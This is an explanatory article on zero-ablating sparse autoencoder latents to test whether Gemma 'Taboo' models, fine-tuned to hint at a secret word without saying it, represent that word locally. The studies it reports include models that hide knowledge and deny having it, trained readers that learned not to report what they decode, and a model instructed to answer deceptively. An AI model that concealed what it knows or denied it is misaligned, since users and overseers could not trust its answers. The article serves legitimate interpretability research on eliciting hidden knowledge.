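# Ablating sparse autoencoder latents at chosen token positions to remove a concept from a language model

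## Sparse autoencoder latents, token positions and what an ablation tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit, called a latent, and many latents seem to respond to a concept a person can name, such as a city or a particular word. Ablating a latent means setting it to zero while the model runs. If the model's behaviour then changes as expected from losing the concept, that is evidence that the model was using the latent for that concept. Researchers run these tests to find out where in a model a concept is represented, and whether it is represented in only one place.

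In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, yet the hints fit it, so something inside the model must represent it. Perhaps a single latent does so at one or two points in the reply, and setting a few activations to zero would leave the model unable to hint at the word. Perhaps hundreds of latents each carry a little of it at every point, or the sparse autoencoder hardly captures it. Telling these cases apart first requires knowing what a language model computes at each step of a text.

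### The residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries a vector called the residual stream through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 of them. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out:

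$$x_{\ell,t} = x_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta_{k,t}$$

Here $x_{0,t}$ is the initial vector for the token at position $t$, and $\Delta_{k,t}$ is what layer $k$ adds there. Because layers only add, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

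Most of the machinery in a layer works on one position at a time. Attention is the exception. An attention head at position $t$ looks back over the positions up to and including its own, gives each a weight $A_{t,j}$, and copies a transformed mixture of their streams into the stream at $t$:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head reads and how it writes, while the attention weights, which depend on the streams, determine which positions it reads from. The head can only move information forward through the text. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* expresses this in terms of interventions, noting that a small change to the stream at position $t$ can alter the final vector at $t$ and every later position, but not at any earlier one.

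The layer at which a token is edited also matters. Geva and colleagues found that attention moves a subject's attributes (such as the country of a named city) to the last token of the prompt at specific layers. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing and editing the residual stream, reports observing this "handoff" directly. Editing the city's token after those layers is probably too late, because the attribute has already been copied to the last token.

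The model repeats this computation for each token it generates. It computes probabilities for the next token, one token is picked and added to the text, and the model runs again at the new position, where attention can read from every earlier position. An edit at one token can therefore affect the rest of the reply both through attention and through the tokens picked afterwards. If an edit covers only some positions, the concept can return by the same routes. Attention can carry it to a new token from positions the edit missed, or the layers can compute it again from hints in the text.

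### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE takes the residual stream at one layer and one token, $x$, and passes it through an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

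The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$. The output $f(x)$ is a list of non-negative activations, one per latent, nearly all of them zero. The decoder sums the latents' decoder directions $d_i$, each scaled by its latent's activation, and adds a second bias. The latents and their directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Gemma Scope's dictionaries have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, far more than the stream has dimensions.

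The output $\hat{x}$ never matches $x$ exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e$$

Training tries to keep both $e$ and the number of active latents small, but these aims conflict. The training loss for Gemma Scope was $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, where the second norm counts the active latents and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. Lieberum and colleagues judge the fidelity of a trained SAE mainly by how much worse the language model predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.

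SAE designs differ mostly in how $\sigma$ decides which latents are on:

- A ReLU SAE keeps every latent whose input to the nonlinearity is positive, and relies on a training penalty on the size of the activations to make positive values rare.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and zeroes the others.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes those below.

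Suppose four latents have pre-activations of −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 3.1. ReLU keeps the last three, TopK with $K=2$ keeps 0.9 and 3.1, and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 keeps only 3.1. The choice matters to anyone who reads activations as evidence that a concept is present, because a latent in a TopK SAE can be off at a token only because others were stronger there. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained *Llama Scope*, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, with TopK and then replaced it with a threshold, partly so that each latent would switch on or off independently of the others.

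He and colleagues also distinguish two ways of describing a latent. The encoder view describes it by the inputs that activate it, and the decoder view by the direction it adds. An ablation acts on the decoder side. Setting $f_i$ to zero at a token removes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the sum, and the effect depends on which later layers use that direction. Ablating a latent that fires reliably on a concept may therefore change little. This gap between what activates a latent and what it affects is one reason Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents.

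Zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network. A neuron or an attention head may never output zero in ordinary use, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer even a dataset average for such parts. Zero is the usual value for an SAE latent, which is off at most tokens, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, names SAEs as the exception to the general objection. But removing the "dance" latent while leaving everything that usually accompanies it may still put the residual stream as a whole in a state that never occurs in practice.

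### Reading a concept without removing it

Two tools look for a concept in the stream without changing anything. The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it were the last layer's. In the form given by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, one applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(x_{\ell,t})\big)$$

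The logit lens ranks the vocabulary as though the remaining layers added nothing. In one model, whose secret word is "smile", the word's probability under the lens peaks clearly around layers 30 to 37. Across the models with secret words, the peaks tend to fall at tokens that are easy to predict from the sentence, such as "a" or "the".

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which is only roughly true. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) obtained interpretable predictions from earlier layers by learning a small correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens in Anthropic's work replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect on present and future tokens. Failing to find a concept with the logit lens at an early layer is therefore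 weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activation vector. High accuracy shows that the vector contains information about the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) finds that this does not imply that the model relies on the property for its predictions, and notes that probes can beat chance even when the property is linguistically meaningless noise that the model is unlikely to use. The paper therefore removes the information from the representation and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Ablating latents applies the same method to labelled components of the representation, and may be more selective.

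### Four senses of "local"

People who ask whether a concept is local or distributed may mean any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same concept.

A concept is local over latents if a few of them carry most of its effect, and distributed if many share it. How many latents are involved depends partly on the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) automatically searched three SAEs for the smallest set of latents that controls which country Gemma 2 2B assigns to a city. The SAEs had equal width (about 65,000 latents) and were at the same layer, but the number of latents selected varied by a factor of more than four: 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in a variant called Matryoshka Batch TopK and 2,828 in the TopK SAE. The attribute covers many cities and countries, so thousands of latents are less surprising here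 than they would be for one secret word.

The model may represent the concept at one or two token positions, with attention carrying it to later ones, or at nearly every position. This is independent of the number of latents. In the "smile" model, one latent that corresponds to the word fires strongly at many tokens of the reply, so the concept looks local over latents and distributed over positions. But firing is only the encoder's output. The hints could depend on just two or three of those activations, and the rest could have no effect.

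*Over layers*, the residual stream carries information forward by default. A word that the lens can read at eight successive layers may have been written only once, in which case removing it at the first of those layers removes it from all eight. Alternatively, several layers may each write the word again, so that if an edit removes it at one layer, the next layer restores it. The lens readings look much the same in both cases, and only an intervention can distinguish them.

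*Inside or outside the dictionary.* Some of what the model represents ends up in the SAE's error, $e$. A concept can be entirely in $e$ if the SAE never learned a latent for it, or partly in $e$ if the latents capture most of its direction but leave a remainder. The other three senses describe how a concept spreads over things the experimenter can select, but the experimenter cannot select the content of $e$ because no latent represents it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps $e$ fixed while ablating latents, so its content passes through to later layers; other ways of writing the edit back discard it.

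### What a drop shows, and what no drop fails to show

An ablation experiment compares a normal run of the model with a run in which the experimenter sets selected latents to zero at selected tokens. The experimenter then checks whether a readout, such as the probability of the secret word, is lower in the second run.

If performance falls after an ablation, the model needed the ablated part in that setting. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results are evidence only about the prompts tested. The removal must also be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the removal method common in earlier amnesic probing with two more precise ones. In two out of three cases, deleting random directions with the older method hurt the model's main task more than deleting the targeted ones did, so the drop from deleting the targeted directions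 was not evidence that the model was using them.

A component being necessary is also different from it being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits in which an output C depends on A and B. If C requires both, knocking out either one breaks it, although neither could produce C alone. If C requires only one of the two, knocking out either one alone changes nothing, although each is sufficient by itself. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that C depends on neither.

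Mueller ties the second circuit to an old puzzle about causation. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one changes nothing, yet it would be strange to say that neither broke it. Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated such exact redundancy in a large language model, and that parallel causes in networks more often add up, so each has a measurable effect. That is a reason to prefer a graded readout such as a logit, because a yes-or-no judgement of whether the hints still fit the word could easily miss the loss of a third of the signal.

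Backups are better documented. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect and compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 per cent. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested for the same effect by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. In the paper's example, removing a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit might lower that logit by only 0.2, and the other 0.3 is self-repair. The paper found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token.

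Part of the repair comes from the model rescaling its final vector before the unembedding, not from backup components. If an ablation shortens that vector, the rescaling amplifies everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to this. In a small model, zero-ablating one head shortened the vector every time on the tokens where that head mattered most. Subtracting a latent's contribution could well shorten it too.

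Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an account that changes what a missing drop means. They gave four chat models true and false statements to judge and found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the verdict. Then they turned that signal down by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to its opposite ($\lambda = -1$), and measured what later components $r$ contributed to the verdict at each setting. The contributions followed a straight line:

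$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. They oppose the main signal even in the intact model, and when an ablation removes the signal, their opposition disappears too. This compensation comes from the lost opposition, not from a backup copy becoming active. On this task, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they audited, well below Rushing and Nanda's figure, though the two studies ablated different components on different text. Neither study ablated SAE latents, so how strongly these findings apply to them is a guess, but the later layers that compensate are present whichever part of the stream one edits.

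Suppose someone zeroes the obvious latent for the secret word at one token and the hints stay as good as before. The word may survive in a second latent, at an earlier token that attention can still reach, or in what a later layer writes. Ablating more latents at more tokens in the same run addresses many of these possibilities, and Mueller recommends testing sets of components for this reason. But if the edit leaves $e$ in place, ablating more latents will not remove a copy of the word in $e$.

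## Choosing a concept and measuring its removal

An ablation can show that a concept was removed only if the experimenter knows the model had it beforehand. The test therefore needs a concept with a known answer, a model that clearly uses the concept before any edit, and a measure of that use that starts high enough for a drop to be visible. Asking the model for a secret word does not meet the last requirement, because a model trained to keep the word secret refuses even before the ablation. A refusal afterward is therefore not evidence that the concept was removed.

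### A secret word as the concept

Cywiński and colleagues named their Taboo models after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. They chose 20 single-token words from a list of common English nouns and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B for each word. Another language model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints or guesses wrong for three to five turns. The researchers discarded any conversation containing the word or a variant of it, so each copy could learn its word only from clues, such as rhythmic steps, music and weddings for "dance".

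They then tried to extract each word from the model's text and from its activations. For the activations, they chose layer 32, which is inside the range where the logit lens peaks for "smile". In one method, they averaged each token's logit-lens probability over the reply, excluded tokens the model had written, and took the highest. In the other, they passed the same layer's activations through a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and ranked the latents by average activation. To score the second method, they matched latents to words by hand. They matched "smile" to latent 9936 and most other words to one latent each, but they matched "dance" to two (14269 and 3115) because no single latent stood out.

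In the table, Pass@10 is the share of models whose word was found in at least one of ten attempts, and accuracy is the share of all attempts that were correct.

| Method | Pass@10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Forced completion, no game played | 15% | 2% |
| Forced completion, after three turns of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
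| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top latent | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, top five latents | 55% | 35% |

These results all concern reading the secret. Cywiński and colleagues never set a latent to zero, so they did not test whether the "smile" model would give worse hints without latent 9936.

The reading scores are also a poor guide to which models an ablation would work on. For nine of the 20 models, the word's latent never reached the top five in any of the ten replies, yet the guesser identified the word for 19 of the 20. The SAE may capture those nine words badly, or their latents may matter at a few tokens but rank below very general latents that are always on when averaged over the reply. Cywiński and colleagues suggest filtering out these general latents.

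### What the follow-up changed

Fine-tuning a model on a single narrow subject can lead it to represent that subject even in unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, including Taboo models for "smile", "leaf" and "gold", with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about smiles can lower its loss by representing smiles all the time. A "smile" latent that fires at nearly every token may therefore be a by-product of training, and the concept would look distributed over positions whether or not the hints depended on it.

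Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, retrained Taboo models for the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data, because reading the activations had worked unrealistically well in an earlier draft without this mixing. They also added 150 examples per word in which the assistant refuses to reveal the word.

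The follow-up also tested whether the fine-tuned models had learned their secret words. The researchers asked each model to think of any word and give one clear hint, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how well the hint fitted the secret word. The original Gemma scored at or near chance. The fine-tuned models scored about as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt told it the word. An ablation experiment can use the fine-tuned model's score as the unedited baseline, the original model's score as the floor that complete removal should reach, and the score with the word in the prompt as a rough ceiling.

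### The prompt has to require the concept

In the follow-up's main test, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, guessed the secret from one exchange. When the user had asked for a hint, it was right 42 per cent of the time from the text alone, 84 per cent with the top logit-lens tokens added, and 85 per cent with tokens from the most active SAE latents added. The same kinds of tokens from the original Gemma lowered its success to 19 and 9 per cent respectively, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning.

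When the user demanded the word outright, none of the methods exceeded 8 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without recalling what it is refusing to say. In that case, there is nothing for an ablation to remove during the refusal, and finding no effect would give no evidence about where the word is represented.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a similar pattern in Taboo models built on Qwen3-8B. They averaged the difference between fine-tuned and original activations at layer 18 and applied the logit lens to the average. The secret word ranked high when a cooperative model gave hints. It was harder to find during refusals and in replies to unrelated requests. For models trained to refuse strictly, some results were close to what shuffled labels would give.

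However, a model's activations sometimes do carry the concept during a refusal. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They tested these readers on 20 Taboo models trained, like the follow-up's, mostly on unrelated chat. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, the readers named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the follow-up's best method that used activations. The follow-up's models of user gender are a clearer exception. They give advice that fits a man or a woman while denying that they know the user's gender. When users asked directly, descriptions of the active SAE latents still let the guesser name the gender 87 per cent of the time. How much a refusal involves the concept seems to depend on the concept and on where the activations are read, so an experimenter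 should check this on the unedited model.

For a secret word, requests for hints are the obvious prompts, and it is worth using many of them. The original study used ten near-paraphrases of "give me a hint" and one deterministic reply to each, so for a single model, one changed guess moves the accuracy by ten percentage points. The follow-up sampled ten replies to each of 100 prompts.

Concept removal in the gender models can also be measured without a guesser, using 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's sex, such as the recommended daily iron intake. Full removal should lower accuracy to about 50%.

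### Comparing the readouts

**The word's probability under the logit lens** takes little compute to measure and varies by degree, but it tracks only one token. In the "gold" model, the top 100 lens tokens include "golden", "bullion" and the word for gold in several other languages. An edit could lower the probability of "gold" without affecting these related tokens, so tracking them as a group is safer.

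The word's probability in the model's output is a much worse measure of removal because Taboo training pushes it down, as *Diff Mining* (2026) points out. That paper looks for tokens whose logits rose during fine-tuning, and for the "smile" model it found associated words such as "photos" and "selfies". The output probability of "smile" has little room to fall, and an ablation that damaged the suppression could even raise it.

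A probe can score well without detecting the concept being removed. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes that identified the hidden word almost perfectly on every kind of prompt, including unrelated ones. But activations from the same fine-tuned copies of the model appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have identified the copy rather than the word. Such a probe could still score near 100 per cent after the word had been completely removed. Testing it on a copy fine-tuned separately for the same word would help show whether it has this flaw.

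Probes can also miss real effects when applied at the wrong token position. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which zeroing a single latent had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, a probe at the final token indicated no change because the latent never fired there. Conversely, a probe's reading sometimes changes while the model's behaviour stays the same.

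A trained reader like those of Karvonen and colleagues can also fail to report a concept that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva trained readers on activations from a Taboo model, then asked them for that model's word. With cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, these readers named the word 35 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for a reader trained on the original model. The word was still decodable inside the failing readers, which had learned not to report it.

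**Another model's guess from the hints** is the closest of these readouts to what the Taboo model is trained to do, and its baseline is high, but the result depends on the guesser. The first Taboo paper names Gemma 3 12B as its guesser in the main text and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the appendix, and the two might well give different results. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same descriptions of words from an Italian edition of the game. They recorded the probability each judge gave to the target's first token, which is more sensitive than counting right answers. One judge ranked the target among its ten most likely tokens for up to 24.7 per cent of descriptions, and the other for no more than 10 per cent. An experimenter has to choose a guesser that does well on the unedited hints and use the same one in every condition.

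If $m$ is the average probability that the guesser gives to the secret word, a simple summary of what survives an ablation is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{ablated}} - m_{\text{floor}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{floor}}}$$

where the floor comes from hints written by the original model, which has no secret. With 0.55 before the edit, 0.30 after it and a floor of 0.05, $R$ is 0.5, so half of the signal remains.

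**Forced completion** starts the model's reply with something like "My secret word is" and lets the model finish it. The follow-up found that this rarely produced "gold" and often produced a wrong word, such as "secret". Success rose sharply when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They conclude that training had suppressed the English token but left the concept available. A failed completion can therefore result from either lost knowledge or suppression already learned in training.

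Playing a few turns first raises the baseline to 70 per cent Pass@10, but it also puts hints in the context. If the edit starts only at the final question, the model can attend to those hints and may infer the word from them. The edit should therefore also be active while the model writes the hints.

These readouts can disagree after an ablation because they depend on different parts of the computation. If the lens probability drops sharply but the hints stay good, later layers or unedited tokens are probably supplying the word, or the hints never depended on the edited direction. If the hints get worse but the probe still detects the word, a trace the model no longer uses may remain, or the probe may be detecting the fine-tuned copy.

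Counting how often a word appears would be a poor test of whether its concept is gone, because a model can avoid the word and still use the concept. Candussio and colleagues used SAE directions to steer Gemma 3 4B away from the forbidden words on each card in a word-guessing game, which is a different edit from zero ablation. Only about 56 per cent of the steered model's descriptions obeyed the rules, compared with 34 per cent without any constraint and 91 per cent when the prompt listed the forbidden words. The steered descriptions were still among the easiest to guess from. Candussio and colleagues think the model kept the associations needed for an informative description.

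### Reading in the layer one has just edited

It is tempting to zero the "smile" latent at layer 32 and then check the logit lens at layer 32. Let $u$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for "smile". Ignoring the normalisation, and supposing that the edit removes only latent $i$'s contribution, the word's score becomes

$$u \cdot (x - f_i\, d_i) = u \cdot x - f_i\,(u \cdot d_i)$$

The decoder direction of a "smile" latent probably points partly along $u$. If it does, the score must fall by $f_i\,(u \cdot d_i)$ when the latent is ablated. The same holds for a linear probe, with its weight vector in place of $u$. This drop confirms that the code edited the right vector, but it is very weak evidence that the model was using the latent, because no later layer has run yet.

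Reading a few layers higher is of limited help because the residual stream carries the subtraction forward, so some of the drop at layer 36 may come directly from the subtraction. The hints are better evidence because they consist of words other than "smile", and they would change much only if later layers had been using what the edit removed.

### Forgetting or breaking

The guesser fails when a model writes nonsense, so the guessing score alone can't distinguish a damaged model from one that has forgotten the word. Damage can also make the word easier to guess. When Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to their models' activations, or sampled at high temperature, the text became less coherent but the guesser did slightly better. The garbled replies sometimes contained signs of the secret, and sometimes the model gave a hint instead of answering a direct question.

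Every ablation therefore needs a separate measure of whether the model still works. One option is to have a grader model score only the coherence of the replies, without being given the secret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used a grader to find the strongest steering that still left the text coherent. Zero ablation has no strength to adjust, but the experimenter can search for the largest number of latents that can be ablated while the text stays coherent.

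Another option is to measure the model's loss on text unrelated to the concept. The same paper replaced the part of the activation along the fine-tuning trace with the original model's value. In models trained on false facts, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning data. On unrelated text, the loss fell in two of the three models. It rose slightly in the third, Gemma 3 1B, but making the same replacement along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so the damage was not specific to the trace. An edit that raises both losses by similar amounts has probably just made the model worse overall.

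For a Taboo model, reading the hints is a more direct check. After a clean removal, the model should still play the game, giving fluent hints that are vague or fit some other word, as the original Gemma does when asked to pick a word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva sorted replies into those that state the word, those that refuse and the rest. An ablation study could add a category for incoherent replies. More refusals would lower the guessing score even if the model kept the concept. Dropping incoherent replies before averaging would hide the damage to the model, so the experimenter should report how many there were.

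Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models that hide two words at once, "leaf" and "moon". They used these models to study their trained readers, but such a model would also suit an ablation well. If zeroing the "leaf" latents ruins the hints for "leaf" but leaves those for "moon" intact, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

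## Choosing which latents to ablate

The latents to ablate are the ones that the hints depend on, which may not be the ones that Cywiński and colleagues matched to the secret words by hand.

The quickest way to find candidates is to search the latents' descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, gives each one a short description, which a language model writes after reading texts that activate the latent. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found these descriptions often unreliable. None of the groups of latents they extracted from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

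A clear description is also a poor sign that a latent influences the model's output. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and scored how well a language model could describe their latents and how well the latents worked for steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to push the text toward a concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, and it fell to 0.08 when they kept only latents with a large effect on the next token.

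### Activation contrast

A more systematic approach is to compare activations in texts with and without the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take each latent's highest activation in a text, $a_i = \max_t f_{i,t}$, and compute

$$D_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,+} - \bar a_i^{\,-}}{s_i}$$

where $\bar a_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,-}$ are the averages over texts with and without the concept, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. Taking the maximum keeps a latent that fires strongly at a single token, which an average over the whole reply would dilute. The subtraction removes the general, always-on latents that crowded the rankings in the first Taboo study.

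A latent can also have a high $D_i$ because it responds to some other difference between the two sets of texts. Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest contrast between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 per cent of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent met the paper's criteria for representing reasoning.

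In the Taboo setting, comparing the "smile" model's hints with ordinary chat would probably select latents for riddles and party games. Comparing its hints with the "moon" model's hints on the same prompts should exclude most of those latents. Latents for words in the hints, such as "photos", would remain, and some of them may be active only because of what the model has just written.

Contrast also measures only what activates a latent, not what it affects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. A ranking based only on activations and outputs put one latent first, but zeroing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the latent in 23rd place raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. *MoRFI* (2026) ranked latents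 by how much their average activation differed between two versions of a model. Five of the twelve latents steered to improve accuracy were missing from the top of that ranking.

### Alignment with a token or a probe

Another score needs no text at all. If $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe for the concept, each latent gets

$$c_i = w \cdot d_i$$

For a single token such as "smile", one can replace $w$ with the token's row $u$ of the unembedding matrix and rank all 16,000 decoder directions by how strongly they point toward it. A latent contributes $f_i\,c_i$ to the probe's reading at a token, but $c_i$ is the same whether the latent fires constantly or never. $c_i$ also does not show whether any later layer uses the direction. Alignment with the word's own token has a further problem in a Taboo model, because it favours latents that promote the word the model has learned not to write.

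Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far alignment can mislead. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer True or False deceptively about factual statements. At layer 20, a probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE by $|w \cdot d_i|$, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent:

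$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|\,\right], \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 latents. Chance would give less than one shared latent in the top 100, so the rankings are related, but most of the latents the probe uses are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

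Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the latents' contributions at layer 20 and let the model answer. Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 latents and 27 per cent with 54, though much larger sets flipped fewer. Ablating latents only on the probe's list flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. Every reply was still a valid True or False. The probe's reading changed most when they ablated the probe-only latents, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared ones. Someone who chose latents by their alignment with a probe and checked the result with the same probe would conclude that the ablation had worked very well, even though it had changed few answers.

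It would be wrong to conclude that gradients are simply better than probes. With 16 latents in every set, the results were:

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the probe's reading, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
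| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The best set came from a sparse mask, trained to reproduce the probe's reading from the products $f_i\,c_i$ with as few latents as possible. The mask used no gradients, and its set shared only three latents with the best-aligned set. Ablating it had about the same effect as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. A probe for a concept can therefore help find latents the model uses, provided the score accounts for how strongly each latent fires, which alignment alone and gradient alone do not.

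It is less clear why the latents on both lists did so well. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that choosing latents on both lists selects those that are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activation, and the gradient ranking barely correlates with activation (0.07).

The experiment covers one model, one layer and one SAE. The random sets had as many latents as the others but were not matched for activity. Most random latents are off at any given token, so their 1 per cent is a weak baseline. The ablation also pushed the model toward answering "False" and did not make it honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

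### Gradient attribution to the readout

Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes the omission. Let $m$ be a differentiable readout, such as the log-probability of a hint. Zeroing latent $i$ moves the residual stream at token $t$ by $-f_{i,t}\,d_i$, and the gradient of $m$ gives the effect of a small movement in any direction, so

$$\Delta m_i \approx -\sum_{t} f_{i,t}\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} m\big)$$

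where the sum runs over the tokens at which one plans to ablate. A latent with activation 12 and a slope of 0.05 along its direction gets a predicted drop of 0.6. A latent with a slope ten times steeper that is off in this text gets zero. One forward and one backward pass per text give the prediction for every latent in the dictionary.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) distinguishes gradients, which find latents that could cause a given completion, from attribution, which finds the latents that did cause it. Their version of attribution replaces a latent's value with its average instead of zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of completions to the same prompt, one showing an unwanted behaviour and one not, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. In both case studies, the top 100 latents by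 attribution difference included more that could steer the model toward or away from the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference.

Differencing would help with secret words too. Attribution to a hint's log-probability alone will give high scores to latents for grammar and hint format, because these contribute to any hint. Subtracting the attribution to a hint for another word cancels much of that contribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model, and a Taboo model that hides two words could supply hints for both.

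Attribution predicts the effects of ablation fairly well. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* zeroed single latents in four models and found that attribution predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a probe. The correlation between attribution's predictions and the size of the effect was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B but below 0.6 in the two Gemma 2 models, so for a Taboo model built on Gemma the scores are better for ranking latents than for predicting the size of an effect. The paper also used several rules to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by a simple difference in average activation in 24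 of them.

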